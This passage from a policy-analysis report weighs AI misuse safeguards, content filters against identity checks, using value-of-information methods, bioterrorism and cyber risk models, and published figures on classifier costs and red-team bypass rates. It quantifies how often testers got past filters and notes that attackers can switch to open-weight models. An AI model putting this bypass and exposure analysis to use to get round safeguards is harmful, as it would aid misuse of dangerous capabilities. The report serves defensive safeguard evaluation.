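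So the result probably wouldn't have changed how either person ranked the two safeguards. The trial may still have been worth running, because a study's value depends on all the results it might have had. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters what they would think the outbreak risk was if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that half the participants succeeded. The median answer was 1.3%, more than four times the original figure. If the colleague's 3% rose by the same factor, it would reach 13%, and the colleague would switch to the checks.

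### Approval linked to research

Health services often have to decide on a treatment while the evidence is limited. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, studied two alternatives to approving or rejecting it. "Approval with research" lets patients have the treatment while researchers collect more evidence. "Only in research" lets patients have it only as part of a suitable study.

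The second option exists because approval can stop further evidence from being gathered. Once a health service pays for a treatment, the manufacturer has little reason to run another trial, and doctors may think it unethical to give half their patients something else. Early approval therefore helps current patients but may deprive future patients of what a trial would have shown.

Claxton and colleagues turned this into a checklist of seven questions. The first is whether the treatment is expected to be cost-effective, and most of the others concern the research: whether it seems worthwhile, whether it could go ahead after approval, and whether its benefits exceed its costs. The checklist also asks whether approval would commit unrecoverable money, and whether some of the uncertainty will resolve with time alone. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive algorithm for approval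 of health technologies*, conclude that it may be right to use a cost-effective treatment only in research. Conversely, a health service may be right to approve a treatment that looks like poor value if doctors can collect the evidence, for example on rare side effects, only by using the treatment widely.

*Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applies the checklist to a repair for complex aneurysms of the aorta, the body's main artery. Few patients need the operation, so perfect information would be worth only about £11 million across all of them, too little to justify a large, long trial. But most of the uncertainty concerned deaths around the time of surgery, which a short trial or a good observational study could measure. The analysis therefore suggested using the repair "only in research".

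An AI regulator considering compulsory identity checks has a similar choice. If it requires them everywhere at once, it will have no unchecked users for comparison and won't know whether the checks caused any fall in misuse. It could require them at a few companies first, which resembles "only in research". Or it could require them everywhere and make companies report how many forged identities they find, which resembles "approval with research".

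The second arrangement is hard to enforce. The 2012 report found that NICE had no credible way to make manufacturers do the research, because withdrawing a treatment from patients to punish a manufacturer would seem unethical. A regulator would have the same difficulty if it threatened to withdraw a working safeguard because a company had failed to study it.

### Keeping options open

Information is useful only to someone who can still act on it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made this point about nature conservation in 1974. A government that waits to build on wild land can still build later, but it can't restore the land once it has built. If it expects to learn more about the land's value, it therefore has an extra reason to wait, even if it doesn't mind risk. Economists call this extra value of waiting option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD lists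 its conditions as uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for the case with two periods:

option value = average of the best later benefit once the facts are known − best later benefit if the choice must rest on averages

This is the formula for the value of perfect information, applied to later benefits and assuming the decision-maker has kept both options open. Michael Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that, for a choice between full development and none, option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

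Suppose a supplier will provide identity checks only on a ten-year contract that the developer can't cancel, while the developer can drop the filter at any time, and the state will become known after one year whichever safeguard is in place. If later years aren't discounted, the contract is worth 10 × $1,920 million, or $19.2 billion. Using the filter for a year and then choosing the better safeguard is worth $974 million plus 9 × $2,102 million, or about $19.9 billion. So the developer should start with the filter, even though the checks have nearly twice its expected annual net benefit. The option value is 9 × $182 million, or about $1.6 billion, which outweighs the $946 million the developer gives up in the first year.

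If the developer could cancel the checks, it should start with them and switch later if necessary. Option value therefore favours flexible safeguards, but it doesn't always favour waiting. The case for waiting is clearer when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download, because it can't later add safeguards to copies it no longer controls.

### How long the evidence lasts

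The most serious practical objection is that AI changes faster than researchers can study it. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the laboratory trial finished, and Hong and colleagues published their paper six months after the trial ended. They warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and they expect the models and people's skill in using them to improve.

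The year of logging needed just over five later years to pay off. Suppose that after the first of those years, the finding has a fixed chance of going out of date each year. If that chance is above about 20%, the logging never pays off. A $100 million study is much less exposed to this problem, because it pays for itself in the first year the developer uses it.

Some findings should last longer than others. A bypass probability measured on one version of a filter may be useless after the next update, but evidence about who attempts misuse and why, or about which laboratory steps beginners fail at even with good instructions, may remain useful through several generations of models.

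### Harm during the study

People can die while a developer is learning. On average, 97 more people die in a year of logging than in a year of the checks. The developer can then expect to save about 11 more lives and $70 million in each later year, because in the ordinary state the filter averts 16 more deaths than the checks and costs $100 million less. If only lives are counted, these gains take nearly nine years to make up for the extra deaths, rather than five when the money is counted too. A regulator might well refuse to accept deaths now in return for later gains that are partly financial.

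This objection applies to using a weaker safeguard to gather evidence, but much less to a study that runs alongside the best available safeguard. Medical researchers have also found ways to limit the harm within a trial. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* describes a design that counts the benefits patients gain or lose while the trial is running. At each interim analysis, researchers can first check whether continuing would be worthwhile even if it removed all remaining uncertainty, and stop at once if it wouldn't be.

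### When the probabilities are disputed

The $182 million figure depends on the 30% probability that the colleague rejects. A critic can therefore say that people who hold this view use a disputed probability to decide whether to investigate it.

In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) recommends calculating the value for every probability that the evidence allows. The table shows this value for five probabilities from 1% to 30%.

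| Chance of severe state | Better safeguard now | Value of knowing the state, per year | Given up by a year of logging | Later years needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Filter | $38M | $299M | 7.9 |
| 3% | Filter | $113M | $276M | 2.5 |
| 6.5% | Tie | $243M | $238M | 1.0 |
| 10% | Identity checks | $234M | $340M | 1.5 |
| 30% | Identity checks | $182M | $920M | 5.1 |

Iskandar proves that the value of perfect information is always lowest at one end of such a range, but may be highest somewhere inside it. Here it is highest at 6.5%, where the filter and the checks tie and the developer has the least basis for choosing between them.

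These figures are for people who each use a single probability. Iskandar separately considers what information is worth to someone who applies a decision rule to the whole range of probabilities. For a developer that follows maxmin expected utility, knowing the state is worth $38 million a year if the developer measures net benefit, but $182 million if it measures remaining deaths plus cost. The choice of measure, which reversed the ranking under this rule, also changes how much the developer should pay for research.

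The developer might also pay for research into which of the two states is true when neither is. And if the dispute is about values, such as whether a death in a catastrophe should count double, research on attackers won't settle it.

### When to ask which safeguard reduces uncertainty

In the example, a developer should choose a safeguard for the evidence it provides only in fairly narrow circumstances. At a probability of 6.5%, one later year is enough to make up for the risk reduction lost during a year of logging, and the developer would do better to ask which safeguard it would learn more from than to argue about which removes more risk. At 30%, the checks remove so much more risk that the developer should install them and look for the evidence elsewhere. Logging also loses its advantage at any probability if a separate study can give the same answer.

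The case for such a study is stronger when many organisations can use the result. Griffin points out that using information doesn't use it up, so it has value in every later decision that draws on it. If five companies faced the developer's choice with the same figures, knowing the state would be worth $182 million a year to each of them and $910 million to all five. Regulators and industry bodies therefore have a reason to pay for research that no single company would fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the laboratory trial's two funders.

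People who disagree about the ranking can agree that the research is worth funding. Suppose a reliable study of the state would cost $100 million. It would be worth $182 million a year to the developer and $113 million a year to the colleague. Anyone who puts the chance of the severe state between 3% and 60% should be willing to pay for the study even if they could use the result for only one year. The developer and the colleague would still want different safeguards in place until they had the result.

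## How many attackers there are and how skilled they are

In the worked example, the content filter costs less per death averted than the identity checks if novices cause more than 29% of the expected harm. Evidence on the skill mix could therefore determine which safeguard ranks higher, while evidence on the base rate mainly helps to judge whether either is worth its cost. Both kinds of evidence are scarce because catastrophic attacks are so rare. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, and no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. Researchers therefore have to combine estimates of the separate steps towards an attack, or ask experts for an overall figure.

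### A model of lone attackers

Righetti, a researcher at the institute GovAI, models the threat from an individual, or a group of up to five people, who deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six quantities:

expected annual deaths = people with the means × laboratory success rate × operational success rate × share who try each year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does

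The laboratory success rate is the share of people who could make a known virus under ideal conditions. The operational success rate is the share of those who could also do it in the real world without getting caught.

Righetti compares the present with a scenario in which AI coaches attackers. In that scenario, a trial has found that AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and expert judges have rated the attack plans it helps them write as satisfactory. The table gives Righetti's central estimates, with an arrow where coaching changes them. The last two rows are calculated by multiplying the others.

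| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success rate | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success rate | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts a year | 0.045 | 0.6 → 1.2 | 2 → 4 |
| Share of expected harm | 74% → 21% | 20% → 61% | 7% → 18% |

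(Righetti's results tables label the operational success rate as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the totals fit only if it is the share who succeed.)

Coaching raises the number of people who could carry out such an attack from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The risk grows proportionally less than the number of capable people because the newly capable are less likely to try.

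Before coaching, biology PhDs make fewer than 2% of the attempts but cause 74% of the expected harm, because almost everyone else fails. An analyst who relied on counting attempts would therefore badly misjudge the skill mix.

Most people also give up early. Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month's work, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In a survey that Righetti draws on, 63% of the successes expected among science graduates come from people who persist for at least a year. AI would therefore have to speed up novices a great deal within their first three to six months to add much to the number who succeed.

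Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without coaching and 0.6% with it. This is only modest support for the model, because they had seen Righetti's figures first. Their answers also varied so widely that some people's 90% ranges did not overlap.

### How AI progress can reverse the ranking

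A safeguard on an AI model can't stop attackers who don't need AI, so the ranking depends on which attackers cause the harm that AI adds. Suppose an early model doubles the laboratory success rate of biology PhDs and helps nobody else. All the added harm then comes from skilled attackers, and the identity checks rank first. Suppose a later model coaches everyone, as in Righetti's scenario. PhDs then cause 12% of the added harm, and the filter ranks first, even though neither safeguard has become better or worse at stopping either group.

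In the worked example's severe state, by contrast, skilled attackers cause 98% of the harm. If people without biology PhDs instead caused 79% of 1,000 expected deaths in that state, the share in Righetti's coaching scenario, the filter would avert about 755 deaths and the checks 600. The filter would then rank first in both states, so the developer and the colleague would not need to resolve their disagreement about how likely the severe state is.

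In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses. Expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, but the model applies the same proportional increase to all three groups, so their shares stay the same. If AI gave this help mainly to trained scientists, the result would be closer to the worked example's severe state.

The shares are sensitive to the assumptions behind them.

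| Assumption | PhDs' share of all expected harm before coaching | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Central values | 74% | 21% |
| Operational success rate of 50% for people without biology PhDs | 59% | 12% |
| PhDs no likelier to try than science graduates | 22% | 5% |
| Coaching makes nobody likelier to try | 74% | 34% |

The 50% figure in the second row comes from Righetti's text, while the tables use 26%. Coaching shifts the harm towards novices under all four sets of assumptions, so the direction of the change is more credible than the size of any one share.

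These shares are hard to apply to the filter, however, because Righetti sorts people by their training in biology, while the filter's bypass probability depends on how well they can disguise a request. A graduate with no laboratory experience may be better at that than a virologist. Righetti also gives PhDs a higher operational success rate, partly because they can offer more plausible reasons for what they are doing. This might also help them pass identity checks, which the worked example assumes are equally effective against everyone.

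### How much AI helps novices

How much AI helps novices seems to depend on the kind of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) finds that language models can enable people with little bioscience training to perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. In the laboratory trial with novices, however, AI did not significantly change how many completed the core tasks. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of Righetti's 10-point threshold, at least over the trial's eight weeks, but later models may reach it.

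Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The result is almost the same in Righetti's model, where the chance of an epidemic doubles if the laboratory success rate rises fivefold for everyone without a biology PhD and nothing else changes. It only doubles because the PhDs contribute much of the risk, and their contribution stays the same.

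Expected deaths could rise much more if AI also makes people more likely to attempt an attack. In Righetti's simulations, they stay below 10,000 a year if the science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if the share of graduates who attempt an attack rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000, a combined effect that testing one change at a time would miss.

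### How rare the intent is

The model's least certain quantity is the share of people who would seriously try to start an epidemic. Righetti counts an attempt as serious if the person puts in at least a month's work. The estimates come from four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past attempts to obtain biological and similar weapons | about 0.01 |
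| Other violence, mainly plots to kill US presidents | about 0.1 |
| Number of people with extreme beliefs, and how often such people act on them | more than 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey answers about science graduates | less than 0.01 to 100 |

Righetti treats the beliefs as a lower bound, since people may attack for other reasons, and the survey as an upper bound, since some answers looked unreasonably high. The highest estimate is five million times the lowest.

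The main text's figure for presidential plots appears to be a mistake. In the appendix, Righetti counts 32 plots since the Second World War and calculates a rate of one per 400 million adults per year, or 0.0025 per million. The main text's figure seems to come from dividing all 32 plots by 400 million. The appendix must be right, because 175 million adults over nearly 80 years make about 14 billion person-years, or roughly 400 million per plot.

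The correction matters because the model's rate for science graduates, 0.03, is the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.1. Replacing 0.1 with 0.0025 would lower the rate to 0.005, one-sixth of its current value. The appendix's overall estimate is lower still, at about one person in a billion, or one-thirtieth of the model's rate.

If the true rate is lower by the same factor in every group, the base rate falls but the skill mix stays the same. If it is lower only for people without biology PhDs, the skill mix changes too. Dividing their rate by six would lower their share of the harm that AI adds from 88% to 55%. Dividing it by thirty would lower their share to 20%, and the identity checks would rank first.

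The ranking depends heavily on how much more likely biology PhDs are than other people to attempt an attack. Righetti's model assumes they are ten times as likely as science graduates, because they know more about what is possible, people are more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at, and the suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was an anthrax researcher. But four of the reviewers thought that people with technical training were less likely to become extremists, two argued the opposite, and no dataset is large enough to show who is right.

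Public records also miss attempts that failed early. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, roughly one every three years. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Terrorism comes in waves, so even a complete record might be a poor guide to the next decade.

### What experts expect overall

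Surveys avoid the need to estimate each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus.

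The experts then assumed two protections. AI companies would keep their models' weights private and guard against users who try to get round the safeguards, and the law would require suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. With both in place, the median estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes nearly 90% of the increase. This doesn't show which protection is more effective. If they work independently, the combined result would be about the same whether each removed 68% of the added risk or one removed 85% and the other 30%.

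The median expert also forecast 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet before seeing the laboratory trial's results, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues later surveyed still gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outcome in the same year. The two groups weren't the same people, but the comparison suggests that experts may react less to a new capability than they predict they will.

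These estimates are not fully independent. Righetti's 0.15% is close to the survey's 0.3%, but Righetti used answers from the survey to set several inputs, and chose five superforecasters from among the survey's participants to review the model. Similar results from three separate research efforts would be much stronger evidence.

An earlier forecasting tournament found a larger gap between groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the tournament's median forecasts of the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of the world's population. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.25% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, while domain experts put it at 1.22% and 8%. The fivefold gap remained after the participants had discussed their reasons.

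Overestimating the base rate fivefold would change a developer's decision only if its model accounted for a small share of the expected deaths. Righetti's coaching scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. If one developer's model accounted for 1% of them, or 120, either safeguard would be worth its cost, because the checks break even at 50 deaths and the filter at fewer. If the base rate were a fifth as high, the model would account for 24 deaths and neither safeguard would be worth its cost. For a developer whose model accounted for 5%, either one would still be worth installing at the lower rate.

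### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are much more common than biological ones, so researchers can estimate their base rate using records of real incidents. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that AI had already given attackers meaningful help in 2025. Its nine models start from data on attacks that used little or no AI, then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage.

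For one of the models, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far estimates of it can differ. The disagreement was greater for AI that could do harder tasks, so the estimates are least reliable for the future AI that worries people most.

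Uncertainty about the number of attackers affects how the filter and the checks rank on cost per death averted only if AI brings in many more attackers of one kind than of the other. Across the nine models, AI does not consistently help one kind more than the other.

That result is tentative because human experts estimated the effects of AI in only one of the nine models. The researchers used language models to simulate experts for all nine, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. The language models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but their quantity estimates were often much lower, and they were more confident, especially about very capable AI. If they also underestimated how many novices AI would attract, the true share of novices would be higher than the nine models indicate.

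In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time already increased the expected damage. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models. To learn the mix of skill among cyberattackers, a developer therefore has to study each kind of attack separately, and may find that the filter works better against one kind and the identity checks work better against another.

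### What would settle the mix

Fairly rough data could show whether novices cause more or less than 29% of the harm that AI adds.

The most direct evidence of attackers' skill would be the training of people who have pursued biological agents or toxins. A database that Righetti uses lists 48 such cases involving individuals between 1993 and 2024, but only 13 if toxins are excluded. The attacker's education is unknown in about half the cases. If it were known for six of the 13, and three of those six had degrees, a 95% interval for the true share of graduates would run from about 12% to 88%. Even a complete list of attempts would not show who would succeed with help from AI.

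Police and intelligence agencies know of plots that never became public. US authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that state or local police have stopped, so even the federal government may lack a full count. An agency could collect these cases and publish only how many of the people involved had advanced scientific training. This would help developers estimate what share of attackers are skilled without giving attackers useful information.

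Laboratory trials could show how much AI helps each group, but they would need to include trained biologists as well as novices. The trial that Righetti describes as a test of the coaching threshold would give 100 science graduates three months and $100,000. If half of them had access to AI and it raised their success rate from 1% to 11%, the trial would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It also wouldn't show whether AI doubles the success rate of PhDs, as the coaching scenario assumes, or leaves it unchanged.

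A developer's count of the accounts it has banned for misuse has the same bias as the filter's log, since it leaves out everyone the developer failed to notice. To help correct this, the developer could ask novices and specialists to pose as attackers, record what share of each group its monitoring catches, and divide the number of real attackers caught in each group by that share. If monitoring caught 90% of the novice testers and 20% of the specialists, and the banned accounts included 90 novices and 10 skilled attackers, the developer would estimate totals of about 100 and 50. With only 20 specialist testers, however, the 95% confidence interval for the specialists' 20% detection rate would run from about 6% to 44%, so the estimated number of skilled attackers could range from 23 to about 170.

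## How well safeguards hold and where blocked attackers go

A developer needs to know who attacks and, for each safeguard, what it costs, how often attackers get past it, and how many blocked attackers find equal help elsewhere. Developers have published useful figures on how much computing power content filters use and how often testers beat them. There are far fewer figures on identity checks, and very few on where blocked attackers go.

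### What safeguards cost

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The first generation, from 2025, raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2026 version adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. Much of the saving comes from screening in two stages. The first stage checks every exchange with a detector that needs little extra computation because it reuses the model's own internal calculations. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the second stage, which uses more computation.

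This fall in cost is large enough to change a ranking. In the worked example, the filter loses first place in the ordinary state once its cost passes $380 million. If a developer spends $2 billion a year on running its model, the computing for a first-generation filter would cost $474 million a year, while the computing for the 2026 version would cost $20 million.

Refusals of harmless queries also matter less than they did in 2025. If users send 100 billion harmless queries a year, the 2026 version refuses 50 million of them. The worked example's filter would be level with the identity checks if these refusals added $180 million in costs, or $3.60 per refusal. At the 2025 refusal rate, 47 cents per refusal would have been enough.

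But a developer can choose to block far more. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. Blocked queries go to a less capable model, so users lose less than they would from a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of diverted biology queries by about 85%, though the filter still blocks professional biology research. The 0.05% figure comes from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and would be far too low for a filter that blocks almost all biology queries.

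Monitoring also produces false alarms that reviewers have to sort through. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation looked harmful. This takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation, but the system wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 78% of those, it would raise about 128 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught. Priority scores help reviewers start with the worst cases.

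| Safeguard | Published cost | Apparently no public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | About 1% more computing; 0.05% of harmless queries refused | Value of the lost answers; refusal rate of Fable 5's broader filters |
| Monitoring | 1% false alarms | Staff time spent on flagged conversations |
| Identity checks | None | Cost per check; customers who leave; legitimate users turned away |

The worked example's $300 million for identity checks is therefore much harder to replace with a real number than its $200 million for the filter. Without such checks, though, a developer may have to suspend a model for all users. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1 because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

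### What testers have found

In Anthropic's early tests, the first-generation classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Later tests count high-risk vulnerabilities. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines one as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

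| Classifier system | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single new classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Early two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final 2026 version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last row is based on a single discovery. If the final version were no better than the previous generation, there would still be about a 15% chance of a result this good.

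An attacker's chance of finding a bypass depends on how long they keep trying, so a rate per query doesn't measure that chance either. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version. If bypasses are discovered at random at the same rate, an attacker as good as the testers would have a 6% chance of finding one in 100 hours and a 44% chance in 1,000 hours.

This could settle the dispute between the developer and the colleague. If skilled attackers got past the filter less than 42% of the time, instead of the assumed 80%, the filter would have the higher net benefit in the severe state as well as the ordinary one. At the testers' rate, attackers who give up before about 900 hours would succeed less than 42% of the time. But the 900-hour estimate is based on only one discovery, and its 95% interval runs from about 160 hours to more than 15 years of full-time work.

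Attackers who get past a filter may also receive worse help from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of a kind that had beaten the previous generation of filters. Claude Opus 4's score on an advanced science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The formula for risk removed assumes that every attacker who gets through receives the model's full help, so it may overstate the harm that gets past a filter.

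### Why bypass in use may differ

Test results depend heavily on who does the testing. No one in Anthropic's bounty programme found an attack on the early two-stage version that worked on every question. Experts outside the programme later found such attacks, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Test results also go out of date. AISI expects people to find new ways around safeguards after a model's release, and more people to try them, so it recommends measuring the risk continuously. The US government imposed its restrictions three days after Fable 5's public release, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a bypass. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

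Attackers can probe a safeguard more easily if they can see when it acts. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's developers on why they initially hid Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in AI development. They reasoned that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause few false alarms because they didn't have to withstand probing as visible ones did. The developers later called hiding the safeguards the wrong tradeoff and made them visible.

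The bypass rate can be lower in real use than in tests if attackers lose their accounts after a few suspicious requests and testers don't. It can also be higher than the developer's records suggest. Zhang and colleagues' system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, so this figure leaves out misuse that both miss. Since June 2026, the system has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

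### When attackers share a bypass

A bypass probability of 0.1 can mean that each novice has a separate one-in-ten chance of getting through, or that in one year out of ten somebody publishes a technique that works for every novice. In the ordinary state, the filter leaves 8 expected deaths a year from novices either way, but in the second case this is an average of 80 in years when a technique is published and none in other years. Expected value gives the same ranking in both cases, but a developer that fears bad years should value the filter less in the second. Unless a method of forgery spreads, failures of identity checks may be less correlated, because each attacker needs a separate stolen identity.

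The bypass probability then depends partly on how quickly bypasses are repaired. If a technique that works for every novice becomes public five times a year and each takes a week to repair, novices can get through about 10% of the time. If each takes six weeks, they can get through 58% of the time, which is above the 55% threshold where the filter stops ranking first on the average ratio.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for bypasses of AI safeguards in cybersecurity that partly accounts for attackers' alternatives. A bypass scores higher if it works on many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack, or is easy for others to obtain. But it gets the lowest rating, whatever its other features, if attackers could already get the same help from existing tools.

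### How much exposure is acceptable

In their July 2026 paper on conditions of release, Anterola and colleagues also work backwards from a limit on harm to the safeguards needed to meet it. Their reference model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic

 introduced in April 2026. Their central estimate is that a model this capable would add $67.9 billion a year to cyber harm if anyone could use it over the internet. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of its level under public access.

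With their multipliers for each kind of release, filtered access leaves $39.3 billion of harm a year and vetted access $0.32 billion. Only vetted access and internal use meet the limit. The identity checks in the worked example, which 40% of attackers get past, would leave about $27 billion.

Anterola and colleagues warn that their verdict that vetted access passes is sensitive to the multipliers, which they describe as their own uncited assumptions. If vetted access left 5% of the harm from mid-level attackers, such as gangs that hold large companies to ransom, instead of the assumed 0.9%, the total would exceed $1 billion. The 1.5% target is also uncertain. It runs from 7.4% down to 0.7% across their range for the cost of cybercrime without AI. The $1 billion figure comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, but they compare it with a whole year's harm.

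Auditors would need to know how often identity checks accept false documents, criminals take over approved accounts and monitoring fails to replace the multipliers with evidence. Anterola and colleagues warn that some of this information may not be public. Even with perfect audits, the calculation would cover only harm done through the safeguarded model and ignore attackers who switch to another.

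### How long a safeguard stands alone

A blocked attacker's obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using a general index of capability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

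The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the open-weight GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

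Blocked attackers can switch to an open model once one that matches the safeguarded model is released, so the important figure is the time between the two releases. For Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, this was 64 days. After that, the original developer's filter can't stop anyone who uses the open model. AISI explains that nobody can monitor or withdraw privately held copies, and that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse. They may not need to, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

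Price is no barrier either. One of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far through the attack.

Suppose the developer judges its safeguards over one model's first year, in the ordinary state, and every blocked attacker switches to an open model as soon as an equally capable one appears.

| Equal open model appears after | Filter, deaths averted | Filter, net benefit | Identity checks, deaths averted | Identity checks, net benefit |
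|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a year | 76 | $560M | 60 | $300M |
| 6.5 months | 41 | $212M | 33 | $25M |
| 64 days | 13 | −$67M | 11 | −$195M |

The filter is worth its cost if the open model takes more than 96 days to arrive, and the checks are worth theirs if it takes more than six months. The filter ranks first however long the open model takes, because novices and skilled attackers switch to it at the same time. In the severe state, both safeguards are worth their cost even if the open model arrives after 64 days, and the checks rank first.

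This calculation may understate the benefit of a delay. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If defenders use it to fix the flaws that the closed model can find, an attacker who later gets an equally capable open model will be too late to exploit them. A developer that keeps releasing stronger models also renews its lead, though its safeguards then make a difference only for the capabilities that open models still lack.

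Attackers may not need a model as capable as the safeguarded ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A criminal who can do that with a free model has less reason to try to defeat the safeguards on a better one.

### Evidence from crime and terrorism

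Researchers in other fields have studied for decades what people do when a security measure blocks them. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run.

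University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex attacks. If each replacement did as much harm as a hijacking, metal detectors would not have reduced the overall risk, even though an earlier study showed a large fall in hijackings. According to a review summarised by Public Safety Canada, detectors reduce hijackings, but other attacks may have replaced them. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

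Ordinary crime usually doesn't move elsewhere when it is blocked. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks down the results. Researchers had looked 572 times for crime moving to other places, times, targets, methods or offences, and found it in 26% of cases. In 27%, they found that crime also fell where the measure didn't apply. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to other places was smaller on average than the reduction the measure achieved.

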